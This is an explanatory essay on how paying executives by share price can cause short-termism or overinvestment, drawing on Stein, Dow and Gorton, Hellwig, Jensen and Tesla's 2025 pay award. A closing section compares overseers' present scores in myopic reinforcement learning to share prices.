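# Paying for the future by a present number: share prices, managerial short-termism and AI objectives

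## What does a share price measure, and why are executives paid by it?

A share is a small part of the ownership of a company, and its price is what investors pay for it today, given what they know and expect. The company may produce cash for decades, so today's price depends mostly on future results. Boards of directors tie executives' pay to this price, and chief executives of large American companies receive most of their pay in shares or in rights to buy them.

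Economists have argued for about forty years over how paying executives by share price affects their decisions. Some say it makes executives serve the distant future, because the price already reflects that future. Others say it leads them to give up long-run value to look better now, which is called short-termism or managerial myopia. The argument now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers train AI systems on scores that people or programs assign today to actions whose results come later.

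### The price as a sum of later payments

What a share gives its owner, in the end, is cash: dividends, and the money a company spends on buying back its own shares. Cash that comes later is worth less today. An investor who can earn 8% a year elsewhere at the same risk will pay 100 now for 108 in a year's time, and no more. The same reasoning, applied to every future payment, gives the standard formula for the price:

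P₀ = E₀[D₁]/(1 + r) + E₀[D₂]/(1 + r)² + E₀[D₃]/(1 + r)³ + …

P₀ is the price today. D₁ is the cash the company pays out per share one year from now, D₂ the cash two years from now, and so on indefinitely. E₀ is the expected value, meaning the average of the possible payments weighted by the probabilities investors give them on today's information. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return investors demand for holding an asset with this risk. Replacing the expected payments with the ones the company will actually make gives the share's fundamental value. The price is an estimate of that value, and it is wrong when investors' expectations are wrong.

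Hardly anyone holds a share for ever, and the formula does not require them to. An investor who plans to sell after a year cares about next year's payment and next year's price, so P₀ = (E₀[D₁] + E₀[P₁])/(1 + r). Next year's buyer will reason the same way about the year after, and so will every later buyer. Substituting each price into the one before it gives the original long sum again, provided that investors do not expect the price to grow for ever as fast as the discount rate. An owner who plans to sell in a year therefore has a stake in payments that will arrive long after the sale.

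These distant payments make up much of the present value. If a company's payments start at 5 per share next year and grow by 3% a year, and the discount rate is 8%, their present value is 5/(0.08 − 0.03), or 100 per share. About 62 of that comes from payments more than ten years away.

Now suppose the company considers a project that costs 100 today and returns a single payment of 250 in ten years. At a discount rate of 8%, that payment is worth 250/1.08¹⁰ = 115.8 today. Investors who know all this will add the difference, 15.8, to the company's value at once, ten years before any money arrives. A quicker project that costs 100 and returns 112 next year would add only 3.7. At a discount rate of 10%, the 250 would be worth only 96.4 today, and the ten-year project would rightly lower the share price, because the owners could earn more by investing their money elsewhere.

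If investors knew everything a manager knows, a manager who cared only about today's price would still take every worthwhile project, however distant its return, because the price would already reflect that return. This would hold even if the manager planned to retire next month. Caring about the current price is therefore not the same as being short-sighted, and any explanation of how one leads to the other must identify where this argument fails.

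### Efficient prices and missing knowledge

The argument about the retiring manager relies on an assumption about what investors know. Financial economists call a market efficient when its prices reflect the available information, and they distinguish three forms of efficiency by what counts as available. In the weak form, prices reflect past prices. The semi-strong form adds all other public information, such as accounts and news. The strong form adds private information, including what only the managers know. The argument needs something close to the strong form, but most evidence for efficiency concerns the weak and semi-strong forms.

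A price can be an unbiased forecast, meaning that it is right on average, without reflecting what a particular manager knows. Suppose that many companies each spend 100 on a project that looks the same from outside. Half of the projects will return 250 in ten years and half will return 200. Each manager knows which kind the company has, but investors know only the proportions. They expect an average return of 225, worth 104.2 today, so they add 4.2 to the value of every company. The true gain is 15.8 for the better projects and −7.4 for the worse ones. The price therefore undervalues each better project by 11.6 and overvalues each worse one by the same amount. These errors cancel across the whole group, and investors could not make money by betting against the prices without learning more.

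A stock market can be efficient in this sense, which concerns only forecasts, even if companies invest badly. Dow and Gorton (1997) examine the link between market efficiency and good investment in *Stock Market Efficiency and Economic Efficiency*, beginning with the price of fish. When fish is expensive, customers buy beef instead, so the price directly affects where the fish goes. Share prices don't direct capital in this way, because companies fund most investment from retained earnings, loans and further issues of securities, and managers, who often own little of the company, decide how much to spend. The share price also reflects the value of the whole company rather than the next project. It can guide investment only indirectly, through the information that managers and owners draw from it.

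In Dow and Gorton's model, the share price carries two kinds of information. Before a decision, it can guide the manager, because traders may know things about an industry's prospects that the manager does not. A fall in the price is then a reason to hold back. After a decision, the price helps the owners judge the manager.

The timing of the model makes this later judgement necessary. A manager receives an investment opportunity, may work to find out whether it is good, looks at the share price, and decides. The manager leaves one period later, and the project pays only in the period after that. Owners who want the manager to make the effort cannot wait for the result, so they base pay on the share price at the time of departure, which reflects the traders' forecast of the result. In this model, pay by share price is a remedy for short tenure because it ties managers' pay to the expected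 results of projects that pay off after they leave.

The remedy works only if somebody does the forecasting. Research costs money, and traders will pay for it only if they can profit by trading on what they find. Dow and Gorton show that this can fail. If the average project loses money, a manager with no information does best to refuse every project. Traders then have no reason to study projects that nobody will undertake, so the price contains no information about them, and the manager, learning nothing from the price, keeps refusing even the good ones. The price is still efficient, even in the strong form, because it reflects all the information there is. Both this outcome and the good one are possible in the same economy exactly when the average project has a negative value.

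Dow and Gorton also replace the stock market with a bank and find that it can do the same two jobs. Its loan officers study projects beforehand and check on them afterwards. The owners need a competent valuation before the results are in, and a traded price is one way to get it.

### Pay in shares, and the date of vesting

A fixed salary is the same whether an executive finds or ignores a project that will bring no profit for a decade. A bonus on this year's profit is worse, because the project adds nothing to it. Shares give the executive part of whatever investors think the decision is worth. This is the usual justification for equity pay, which companies provide in several forms.

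A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. With a fixed price of 50, the holder gains 20 if the share rises to 70 and loses nothing if it falls to 30. *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, by Hodgson, Marchis-Mouren and Jones, describes restricted stock units as awards that turn into shares after a set time if the executive is still with the company. Performance share units do so only if the company also meets stated targets. The most common long-term target is also based on the share price. Nearly three quarters of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, use total shareholder return, which is the rise in the share price plus dividends.

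Options made up 87% of the stock-based pay that the largest American companies granted their chief executives in 2000, and 12% in 2024, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. Their share fell partly because an executive who shares in the gains but not the losses, as in the example above, may take risks that the owners would refuse.

Equity as a whole has meanwhile become a larger part of executive pay. *Pay Trends* (Malafis, Beleuta and colleagues, 2026), written for a pay consultancy, examined 140 American companies with a median revenue of $15.6 billion. Long-term incentives made up 73% of a chief executive's target pay in 2025, the annual bonus 17% and salary 10%. For the S&P 500, *Pulse on Pay* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) gives a lower average of 66% for 2023, up from 54% in 2012. About 95% of the companies in *Pay Trends*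 that grant long-term incentives include shares that depend on performance.

Those figures value awards on the day they were granted. The Economic Policy Institute also counts what executives received once their shares had vested and they had exercised their options. By that measure, stock made up 79% of pay at the 350 largest companies in 2024 (projected from part-year data), up from 68% in 2006. Stock's portion of pay varies with the sample and the valuation date, but it is well over half by any of these measures.

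Incentives may not be the whole explanation for this growth. The Economic Policy Institute argues that executives use their influence over boards to obtain more than their work is worth, while some economists see a competitive market for rare talent. Equity pay also rewards luck, because most share prices rise when the whole market does. Even so, an executive who holds a large equity award gains from a higher share price and so has an incentive to raise it, whatever the board's reason for granting the award.

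The executive can collect that gain only after the award vests, which is when he or she becomes free to sell shares or exercise options granted earlier. An executive who leaves before then usually loses the award. *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen) cites an earlier finding that most vesting periods run from three to five years. The range seems to be narrowing. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season* (Benedict and Sayo, 2026) reports that three years is increasingly the standard, as companies give up both shorter and longer schedules, and that fewer than 10% of S&P 500 companies have time-based awards with horizons of five years or more.

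An executive whose shares vest in year three of the ten-year project will sell them at that year's price. Year ten can affect the proceeds only through what investors believe about it in year three. In the theory that Edmans and colleagues test, when equity vests therefore matters more than how much there is, because pay that vests soon can shorten an executive's horizon and pay that vests late can lengthen it.

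### Tesla's award of 2025

The carmaker Tesla granted the largest award of this kind to its chief executive, Elon Musk, in September 2025. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the American securities regulator, sets out the terms. Musk can earn up to 423.7 million shares, 12% of the company on an adjusted count, in twelve equal parts. He earns each part only if Tesla's market value, which is the share price times the number of shares, reaches a set milestone. The lowest milestone is $2 trillion, the next nine rise in steps of $500 billion, and the last two rise in steps of $1 trillion, to $8.5 trillion. Meridian Compensation Partners (2025) put Tesla's market value at about $1 trillion when the award came to a vote.

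The board evidently wanted the award to depend on more than a brief rise in the share price. Tesla's average market value must reach each milestone over both a six-month and a thirty-day period. Each market milestone must also be paired with an operational one, either a product goal, such as a million robotaxis in commercial operation, or a level of adjusted profit, from $50 billion to $400 billion a year. Shares that Musk earns in the first five years vest only after seven and a half years, and those he earns later vest after ten. He must hold all of them for five years after earning them. When the shares vest, Tesla deducts $334.09 per share, the price on the day of the grant, so Musk profits only from the rise above that price, much as he would with an option.

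Even so, if another company takes Tesla over, market value alone decides which parts Musk has earned. From the fourth year on, he can also earn a part without an operational milestone if an outside event badly damages Tesla's chances of reaching a product goal (other than the one for vehicle deliveries) and market value has held up over a full year's average. Once reached, a milestone still counts if the share price later falls. Musk's shares would be worth less, but he would keep them, subject to Tesla's rules on restated accounts and continued service.

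The two large firms that advise shareholders on how to vote, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, recommended voting against the proposal, according to Meridian Compensation Partners. But on 6 November 2025 more than 75% of the votes cast were in favour.

The award's later history shows how much a present valuation can differ from the pay an executive has received. Tesla first estimated the award's fair value at $87.75 billion. In spring 2026 it reported total pay for Musk of $158 billion for 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk's Tesla compensation totals $158 billion for 2025* (2026). About $132 billion of this was the award, assuming Tesla would meet every performance condition. The other $26 billion was an interim award that Musk had already forfeited because his 2018 pay package was back in force. Tesla had met none of the new milestones, and Musk's realised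 pay for the year was zero.

Tesla's market value was then $1.2 trillion, more than about a dozen other carmakers combined. Peterson, in *Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Last Year Surpassed $158 Billion*, attributes this to the premise that the company can deliver driverless taxis, humanoid robots and advances in AI. Such a price depends almost entirely on the later terms of the formula. Musk can raise it by building the robots or by persuading investors that they will come, and only the operational milestones and long vesting period in his pay package distinguish between the two.

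### A present score in the training of AI systems

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make actions that brought a high reward more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the points. For work that has no built-in score, an overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, looks at what the system did and scores it.

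Reward is what comes in at one step. Value, in the technical sense of the field, is the total reward to expect from a situation onward:

V = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

R₀ is the immediate reward, R₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, that corresponds to 1/(1 + r) in the price formula. If such a system were given the project above as a task, it would receive a reward of −100 now and 250 ten steps later. With γ = 1/1.08, investing has a value of 15.8, the same as before. The value of a situation can also be broken down like a price, into the reward expected now plus the discounted value of the next situation.

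Ordinary reinforcement learning uses later rewards to reinforce earlier actions, so the 250 eventually counts in favour of the investment. Myopic training instead reinforces each action using only the score it receives immediately, which amounts to setting γ to zero. If the score records only immediate results, the investment earns −100 and the system learns to avoid it.

But the immediate score can include the future. An overseer who understands the project can forecast the 250, discount it, and give the decision a score of 15.8 on the day. Myopic training will then reinforce a ten-year investment, even though no reward from year ten is ever credited to the decision. The overseer's score, like a share price, is a present number for later results, and it too can include only what the overseer can foresee at the time.

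## Why can a forward-looking price produce short-sighted managers?

In the 1980s economists disagreed over whether gaps in investors' knowledge lead executives who care about the share price to be short-sighted. Takeovers in America had reached record levels, and critics argued that fear of a takeover pushed managers to sacrifice long-term benefits for short-term profits.

In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, the economist Michael Jensen replied that the critics were confusing the claim that managers undervalue distant cash with the claim that investors do. Jensen believed that some managers are short-sighted, because they hold few shares and their pay depends on accounting profit, or because they misunderstand what determines share prices. He saw no evidence that investors are short-sighted. Investors pay very different prices for companies with the same current earnings, and they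 were buying shares in start-ups with little record of earnings, such as the biotechnology company Genentech. An American regulator's study of 324 companies found that those with more institutional shareholders did not spend less on research.

The argument about the retiring manager leads to the same view. If managers cannot systematically fool investors, dropping a good project to improve this year's profit will only lower the share price. A manager who cares about the price will therefore keep the project, so the remedy for a short-sighted manager is to give them more shares.

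Stein (1989) argues in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that managers can be short-sighted even when share prices are forward-looking. In his model, investors are right on average and everybody calculates correctly, yet managers drop good projects, and they drop more of them the more they care about the current price.

### Lasting and passing earnings

Stein starts with what a company would earn if its manager never sacrificed the future. These natural earnings, written e*, have two parts:

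e*ₜ = zₜ + vₜ

The lasting part, z, is last year's z plus a random change, up or down, that is permanent. The passing part, v, is a new random amount each year and has no effect on later years. A customer who will reorder every year adds to z, and a single large order adds to v. Neither investors nor the manager can observe the two parts separately, so after a good year nobody knows how much of the improvement will last.

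Investors therefore forecast future earnings from a weighted average of past ones, and α₀ is the weight they give to the latest year. It is close to zero when most of the variation in earnings is temporary, and close to one when the lasting part changes a great deal from year to year. When the yearly changes in the lasting part have half the variance of the temporary part, α₀ is 0.5, so investors give this year's earnings a weight of a half, last year's a quarter, the year before that an eighth, and so on.

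If α₀ is 0.5, an extra 100 of earnings this year raises the forecast for every future year by 50. At a discount rate of 10%, 50 a year for ever is worth 500 today. Extra profit in one year can therefore add several times its own amount to the company's value, and investors are right to react this strongly as long as the profit is natural.

The manager, however, can also produce a good year by borrowing from the next one. No bank is involved. The manager skips spending that would have paid off next year, or sells an asset too early. This raises current earnings by b and lowers next year's by c(b), so the company reports

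eₜ = e*ₜ + bₜ − c(bₜ₋₁)

The first unit borrowed costs 1 + r next year, because the manager first gives up a project that returns only the discount rate, r. Further borrowing means giving up better projects, so each unit costs more than the one before. The cost of the last unit is the slope of the cost function, c′(b), and equals one plus the return on the best project given up. That return is also the lowest the manager will accept when approving projects. The owners do best when b is zero and the manager approves every project that returns more than r.

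Investors see the reported earnings, but they do not see b.

### What the manager gains by borrowing

The company pays out all its earnings each year. The manager collects this year's payment, sells a fraction π of their shares at the market price P, and keeps the rest. The fraction can represent several kinds of pressure, since a takeover may force a sale, the company may need to issue shares, or pay may depend on the current price. Stein cites a survey of about 500 large companies in which American executives ranked a higher share price second among nine objectives, while Japanese executives ranked it last. This suggests that π differs between countries, although stated aims are weak evidence of how executives invest.

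For each share held at the start of the year, the manager wants to maximise

eₜ + πPₜ + (1 − π)eₜ₊₁/(1 + r)

Earnings after next year drop out because this year's borrowing does not affect them.

Suppose the manager borrows one more unit. This year's payment rises by 1. Investors take the extra unit for natural earnings, so the price rises by α₀/r, and the manager gains πα₀/r on the shares sold. Next year's earnings fall by c′(b), which costs the manager (1 − π)c′(b)/(1 + r) on the shares kept. Borrowing pays until the gain and the cost are equal:

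1 + πα₀/r = (1 − π)c′(b)/(1 + r)

Solving for c′(b) gives Stein's result:

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] · [1 + πα₀/r]

A manager who sells nothing demands a return of r, as the owners would wish. Selling raises the required return through both brackets. The first grows because whoever buys the shares bears part of next year's loss. The second grows because the manager sells at a price that treats part of the borrowed profit as permanent. With r at 10% and α₀ at 0.5, the formula gives:

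| Fraction sold now (π) | First bracket | Second bracket | c′(b) | Return the manager demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.100 | 1.00 | 1.100 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 1.122 | 1.10 | 1.235 | 23.5% |
| 0.10 | 1.222 | 1.50 | 1.833 | 83.3% |

A project might cost 100 this year, hidden among ordinary expenses, and return 120 next year. That return is worth 109.1 today, so the owners want the project. All amounts here are the portion that belongs to the manager's shares. If the manager is about to sell 2% of those shares, dropping the project adds 100 to this year's payment and 10 to the sale proceeds, because the value of the shares rises by 500. The manager keeps the other 98% of the shares, and so loses 98% of 109.1, or 106.9. The gain of 110 is larger than the loss, so the manager drops the project.

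These percentages illustrate the formula and are not estimates of what real managers demand. They depend heavily on the assumption that the manager sells some shares now and holds the rest for ever. Stein admits in a footnote that this is slightly inconsistent, because the same manager will sell again next year, and suggests imagining a succession of managers instead.

A manager who sells the same fraction every year, and plans accordingly, is still short-sighted, but much less so than one who sells once. Moving profit into this year raises the price at this year's sale, but the resulting shortfall lowers the price at next year's. The second bracket then cancels out, and the required returns fall to 12.2% for π = 0.02 and 22.2% for π = 0.10. The very high figures apply to managers who sell once and do not need a good price later.

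The formula does not include the number of shares the manager owns, because doubling the holding doubles both the gain and the loss from borrowing. Jensen's remedy of giving managers more shares therefore helps only if they keep a larger fraction of those shares. This fits the theory that Edmans and colleagues test, in which the vesting date matters more than the amount of equity.

### Why nobody is fooled and the waste persists

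Investors in the model know the manager's incentives, so they can work out how much the manager will borrow each year and correct the reported figures for it. Economists call the manager's behavior signal jamming, which means distorting a signal that others use to infer something, even though they allow for the distortion.

Suppose a manager with π = 0.02 borrows 100 every year to inflate earnings. If the cost of each further unit rises steadily from 1.10 to 1.235, the 100 costs about 117 a year later. In every year after the first, a company with natural earnings of 500 therefore reports only 500 + 100 − 117, or 483. Investors correctly add back 17 to infer natural earnings of 500, and correctly expect the company to go on paying out about 483 a year. They therefore value it at 4,830, compared with 5,000 without the borrowing.

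Suppose the manager stops borrowing. The company must still repay 117 for last year's borrowing, so it reports 383. Investors assume it has borrowed as usual, so they add back 17 and infer natural earnings of 400. They cut their forecast for every future year by 50, and the company's value falls by 500. The manager loses 100 in this year's payment and 10 on the shares sold. Having nothing to repay next year is worth about 104 today on the 98% of shares the manager keeps. The manager therefore loses about 6 by stopping, although an owner who never sells would gain about 6.

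Stein compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. The best outcome would be for the manager not to borrow and for investors to expect this. But if investors expected no borrowing, the manager could gain by borrowing, so their expectation would be wrong. The manager may promise to stop, and may even want to, but investors cannot check the promise. They keep correcting for the usual amount of borrowing, so a manager who borrows less appears to run a weaker company.

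Buyers of the shares lose nothing on average, because the price they pay already reflects the opportunities the company is expected to waste. The loss falls on the people who owned the company when investors first came to expect the waste.

### The part that investors cannot see

Everything in this result depends on hidden investment, meaning spending on the future that outsiders cannot tell apart from ordinary cost. If investors could see b, they would remove it from this year's earnings and lower the price by the present value of next year's loss. The manager's condition would become

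1 − πc′(b)/(1 + r) − (1 − π)c′(b)/(1 + r) = 0

The two terms containing π add up to c′(b)/(1 + r), so c′(b) = 1 + r whatever fraction of their shares the manager sells. Even a manager who sold every share today would approve every worthwhile project. The standard argument is therefore right for investment that investors can see and value correctly.

Stein's examples of hidden investment are ordinary business decisions that outsiders can mistake for higher costs or weaker profits. A company may assign extra staff to its clients to keep them for years, but the wages look like a rise in operating costs. It may also hold prices down to win customers who will later find it troublesome to switch, and outsiders who don't know the state of demand see only thinner profits. Accounting rules help by listing research spending and unusual gains separately, but Stein doubts that any rule can separate all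 investment from running costs. Studies that measure spending on plant and equipment may therefore miss the problem, because investors can see that spending easily and managers have the least reason to cut it.

The incentive to inflate current earnings also depends on the weight α₀, which weakens the argument from Genentech. Current earnings reveal little about a start-up whose product does not exist yet, so α₀ is close to zero and the manager gains almost nothing by inflating them. A mature company's earnings are a better guide to its future, so its managers feel more pressure to inflate them. A young research business may therefore be better off outside a mature company, which might divert the research money to support current profits.

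Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker, for example, set up a venture capital subsidiary in 1980 and by the end of 1984 had put more than $28 million into over a dozen technology companies. Accounting rules let it carry these stakes at cost, so the companies' running losses did not reduce its reported profit. In 1985 the rules changed and it had to include their expenses, which averaged 18% of its profits over the next three years. The subsidiary's new investment fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986 and recovered only to $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog Devices' own research spending grew quickly.

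Stein calls the Analog Devices case suggestive. It fits the idea that managers protect reported profit better than the idea that they cut investment that investors can't see. Analog Devices listed the venture expenses separately, so, as Stein acknowledges, investors could see them and allow for them. The company may also have had other reasons to slow down.

Frésard (2023) reports a broader test of whether missing information holds back investment. Companies with long-term projects invested more when investors' long-term information improved, and companies with short-term projects did the same when short-term information improved. The effect was stronger where managers prioritized the current share price. This is roughly what we would expect if managers neglect projects that investors cannot judge. Other gaps in knowledge may have other effects. *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to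 Under- or Over-Investment in Long-Term Projects* (Bebchuk and Stole, 1993) also considers firms that invest too much.

### Cuts that carry information

Stein's manager knows no more than investors do about the company's natural earnings, so investors learn nothing from the borrowing. Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, change that assumption. In their model, bad news lowers a company's share price, and only the manager knows whether the damage is temporary or permanent. Investors have no reason to believe a reassuring statement. But if the damage is temporary, the manager can cut research to report higher earnings, which a permanently damaged company would find costly to imitate. The cut still wastes good projects, but investors learn something from it.

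Aghamolla and colleagues test this using a 2003 scandal in which American regulators investigated several mutual fund groups for illegal trading. Customers withdrew their money, so the funds sold shares for reasons unrelated to the companies themselves. Companies in which these funds owned more shares were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts by cutting research. An increase of one standard deviation in the funds' ownership raised the likelihood by 16.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 11.2%. Among companies more exposed to the funds, those that made such cuts earned better share returns over the next three years than matched companies that were more likely to have suffered lasting damage.

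The returns suggest that the companies making the cuts were sound. They are weaker evidence that cutting research helped, because a price pushed down by temporary selling should recover anyway. The study also finds that the pattern was stronger at companies under more short-term pressure from fund shareholders. Concern with the current price can therefore increase both informative and uninformative cuts.

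### A manager with a reputation to build

An earlier model, Narayanan (1985), explains short-sightedness without using the share price. Managers have private information about their own decisions, and their wages depend on their reputation. They may therefore prefer a project that pays off quickly, because it raises their reputation and wages sooner, even if a slower project would be better for shareholders.

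Narayanan finds that this incentive is weaker when the manager is more experienced, the contract is longer or the business is riskier. Each result has a plausible explanation. Employers already know what an experienced manager can do, so one more year of profit changes their opinion little. A longer contract gives slower projects time to become profitable before the next wage negotiation. In a riskier business, profit is weaker evidence of the manager's ability, much as it is weaker evidence of the company's future when α₀ is low.

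In Narayanan's model, outsiders are trying to judge the manager's ability, and a manager who owns no shares may still prefer quick profits. In Stein's model, they are trying to judge the company's future earnings, and the manager gains only through the share price. Replacing a profit bonus with shares would therefore not remove the incentive Narayanan describes, because early success would still improve the manager's reputation. It would also add the incentive Stein describes if the manager could sell the shares soon.

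### When the price itself is wrong

In Stein's model the price is as accurate as the public information allows. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* identifies two likely ways in which short-term trading harms investment. One is an information gap between managers and shareholders, and the other is excess volatility, which arises when prices move because of trades unrelated to a company's prospects.

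*The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (Hellwig, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, studies how wrong prices affect companies. It concludes that market efficiency is sufficient for sound corporate planning and, except in special cases, necessary. Stein's title, which pairs efficient markets with inefficient firms, seems to contradict this.

In Hellwig's model, initial shareholders decide how much capital to invest in a company, and no manager has interests separate from theirs. After news about the company's prospects arrives, they sell it to a second group of shareholders, or close it if nobody will pay a positive price. The new owners hire workers and collect the revenue. A plan is sound if no other plan would make one group of shareholders better off without making the other worse off.

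In this model, the market is efficient if the price of each unit of capital equals its expected revenue minus wages, given the public news, for every possible piece of news and every level of hiring. Hellwig equates this condition with semi-strong efficiency. When it holds, initial shareholders who want the highest sale price also choose the investment that creates the most value for themselves and the buyers together.

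In the model, prices are wrong even though every informed trader reasons correctly. Some traders have private information, others buy at random, and the price depends on the trader who is indifferent between buying and not buying. In equilibrium, this trader's private information matches what the price reveals, so the same news enters the price twice. Suppose the private signal and the price are each as precise as what everyone knew beforehand. News that justifies raising an estimate by 0.5 then raises the estimate reflected in the price by 0.67. The market therefore overvalues the company after good news and undervalues it after bad news. The overvaluation can lead the initial shareholders to invest too much.

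Undervaluation can lead shareholders to close a good company. Suppose the new owners would spend 60 on workers and could expect revenue of 100, for a profit of 40. If the trader who determines the price expects revenue of only 55, the company appears to be worth less than nothing, and the initial shareholders shut it down. A promise to hire fewer workers could bring the price above zero, but the new owners would break it because hiring more would bring them more profit. Tying a chief executive's long-term pay to the price can enforce the promise. After good news, however, the same contract encourages the executive to hire too many workers, because the market overvalues the revenue they will bring in.

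Hellwig's theorem shows that planning is sound only by coincidence when prices are inefficient, but it does not show that the resulting losses are usually large. For any given share of revenue going to wages, the losses shrink to zero as random trading disappears, and they become extreme only when hiring responds very strongly to expected returns.

The two results are consistent because they make different assumptions about what investors can see. In Hellwig's model, buyers pay for the capital the company actually has, so an owner who invests less receives a lower price at once. In Stein's model, investors see only reported earnings. If the manager in the example above secretly borrowed another 100, the company's market value would rise by 500, while the true value of its future payments would fall by at least 112. In equilibrium, investors price the company correctly because they expect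 the borrowing that takes place. But the manager still weighs the gain in market value against the loss in true value at every decision.

In Hellwig's model, prices that correctly reflect public information are therefore enough for sound planning only because the amount invested is public. Hellwig lists Stein's article among explanations of short-termism that rely on psychological or belief biases, but Stein's managers and investors are both rational. The problem in Stein's model is that investors cannot see how much a manager has spent on the future. Making that spending visible would still not be enough if the market then mispriced it.

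## When does pay by share price lead to too much investment instead?

In Stein's model, managers cut spending that investors cannot see. But companies announce many of their largest investments, such as factories and takeovers, so investors know how much a company is spending, though they may not know whether it is spending well. Bebchuk and Stole show that managers who care about the share price both now and in the long run invest too little in long-term projects when investors cannot see the amount, and too much when investors can see the amount but not how productive it is.

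### Hidden amounts and hidden quality

When investors cannot see a cut in investment, pay by share price works much as in Stein's model. Suppose a manager gives equal weight to the current price and the company's eventual value, and can save 10 this year by dropping customer service that would bring in future business with a present value of 13. Investors don't see the cut, so they value the company at least 10 higher, while its eventual value falls by 3. With half the weight on each, the manager gains at least 5 and loses 1.5, and so makes the cut.

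Now suppose the company is building a factory, and everyone can see what it costs. Half of all companies have strong prospects and half have weak ones, but only their managers know which. The net gain is the present value of what the factory earns, minus its cost:

| Company | Net gain from spending 100 | Net gain from spending 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 35 |
| Weak | 10 | −25 |

Every company should spend only 100, because even for a strong company the second 100 brings in only 95. But if they all spend 100, investors cannot tell them apart and add the average gain of 25 to each price. With equal weights again, the manager of a strong company values this outcome at half of 25 plus half of 40, or 32.5.

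That manager can do better by spending 200 if investors take the larger factory as evidence of strong prospects, because the price and the eventual value then both rise by 35. The manager of a weak company will not copy this. Copying would be worth only 5 (half of the 35 rise in price minus half of the 25 fall in eventual value), while spending 100 is worth 10 even when investors know that the company is weak. So strong companies spend 200, investors correctly infer that they are strong, and each strong company wastes 5. Economists call this signalling, which means taking a costly action that reveals private information because others would lose more by copying it.

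As in Stein's model, the waste persists even though investors value every company in this example correctly. The same manager could both neglect customers and build too large a factory, since investors see only one of the two decisions. Publishing the amount a company invests would therefore not be enough to correct its choices, because investors would also need to know what the money is likely to earn.

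### When the market overpays for growth

Managers have another reason to overinvest if the market misprices investments that everyone can see. Albagli, Hellwig and Tsyvinski (2023), in *Imperfect Financial Markets and Investment Inefficiencies*, study a market like the one in Hellwig's later paper, where the price rises too far after good news and falls too far after bad news. These errors cancel on average if a company's possible gains and losses are symmetrical. But if a company could gain far more than it could lose, its price overshoots more on the way up than on the way down. Even before any news arrives, its owners can expect to sell shares for more than they are worth. Investing more increases the overpricing, so they invest too much. A company with a small chance of disaster is instead underpriced on average and invests too little.

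The size of the mistake has a simple formula:

K/K* = (1 + πΔ)^(1/χ)

K is what the company invests and K* is the best amount. As in Stein's model, π is the fraction of shares sold. Δ is the proportion by which the market, on average, overvalues the return on the investment. χ (chi) measures how quickly costs rise as the company expands. If the owners sell half their shares and the market is wrong by 20% in either direction, values that the paper uses in its simulations, the results are as follows:

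| χ | Rise in the cost of the last unit if investment doubles | Investment if overvalued (best = 100) | Net gain kept | Investment if undervalued (best = 100) | Net gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 110 | 99% | 90 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 161 | 81% | 59 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 259 | 0% | 35 | 70% |

The same pricing error does almost no harm when a company is hard to expand, but removes the whole gain from investment when expansion is easy. If the costs of expanding rise even more slowly, the owners of an overvalued company knowingly approve investment that loses money, because what buyers pay for their shares will more than cover the owners' part of the loss. An undervalued company can at worst invest nothing and forgo the gain.

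Owners make the decision in this model, but a manager who expects to sell half their shares would face the same trade-off. Albagli and colleagues suggest that owners tend to overinvest in growth companies and underinvest in mature ones. Finance is their main example of an industry at risk of large mistakes, because it can expand easily and limited liability protects shareholders from the worst losses. These are theoretical predictions, and the 20% error is an illustration, not an estimate for any real market.

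### Defending a price that is already too high

In the 1980s, Jensen saw giving managers more shares as a remedy for short-sightedness. His *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005) describes how this can do harm when a company's shares cost far more than they are worth, perhaps twice or ten times as much. Such a company cannot earn enough to justify its share price, except by luck. If the chief executive admits this, the price falls at once, and the board may look for somebody who promises to do better.

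Many chief executives therefore try to look as if they are meeting expectations. They buy other companies with their overpriced shares, or raise money cheaply for risky projects that investors wrongly expect to succeed. Some eventually turn to fraud. Jensen compares equity pay in this situation to petrol on a fire, because the executives' wealth depends on keeping the share price high.

The online toy shop eToys is one of his examples. On its first day of trading in May 1999, its chief executive's shares reached a value of $850 million, and he told his finance chief that they would live to regret it. The company still built capacity for $500 million of sales, but sales peaked at $200 million. eToys filed for bankruptcy protection 21 months after going public.

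The telecommunications company Nortel bought 19 businesses for more than $33 billion between 1997 and 2001, many of them with its own shares. It later wrote off most of these purchases and closed most of their operations. Jensen puts the loss to its 1997 shareholders at $44.5 billion, the difference between Nortel's market value at the end of 2001 and the $68.5 billion it needed to give them a return of 12% a year. This figure probably overstates the harm from the acquisitions, since the collapse of the telecommunications boom would have hurt Nortel even if it had bought nothing.

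A study by Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, which Jensen cites, provides broader evidence from takeovers. Between 1998 and 2001, shareholders of acquiring companies lost a total of $240 billion in the three-day periods around takeover announcements, compared with $4.2 billion in all of the 1980s. In the 87 worst deals, they lost $2.31 for every dollar their company spent on the takeover. A buyer can hardly waste more than it pays, so much of this loss must have come from investors valuing the acquirer itself less highly. The figures are therefore better evidence that the acquirers were overvalued than of how much they wasted.

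The timing of acquisitions also suggests that some executives buy companies to support their share price. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans, 2019) reports that when more of a chief executive's equity is vesting, returns are higher in the two quarters around an acquisition and lower over the following four years.

### Hiding a slowdown

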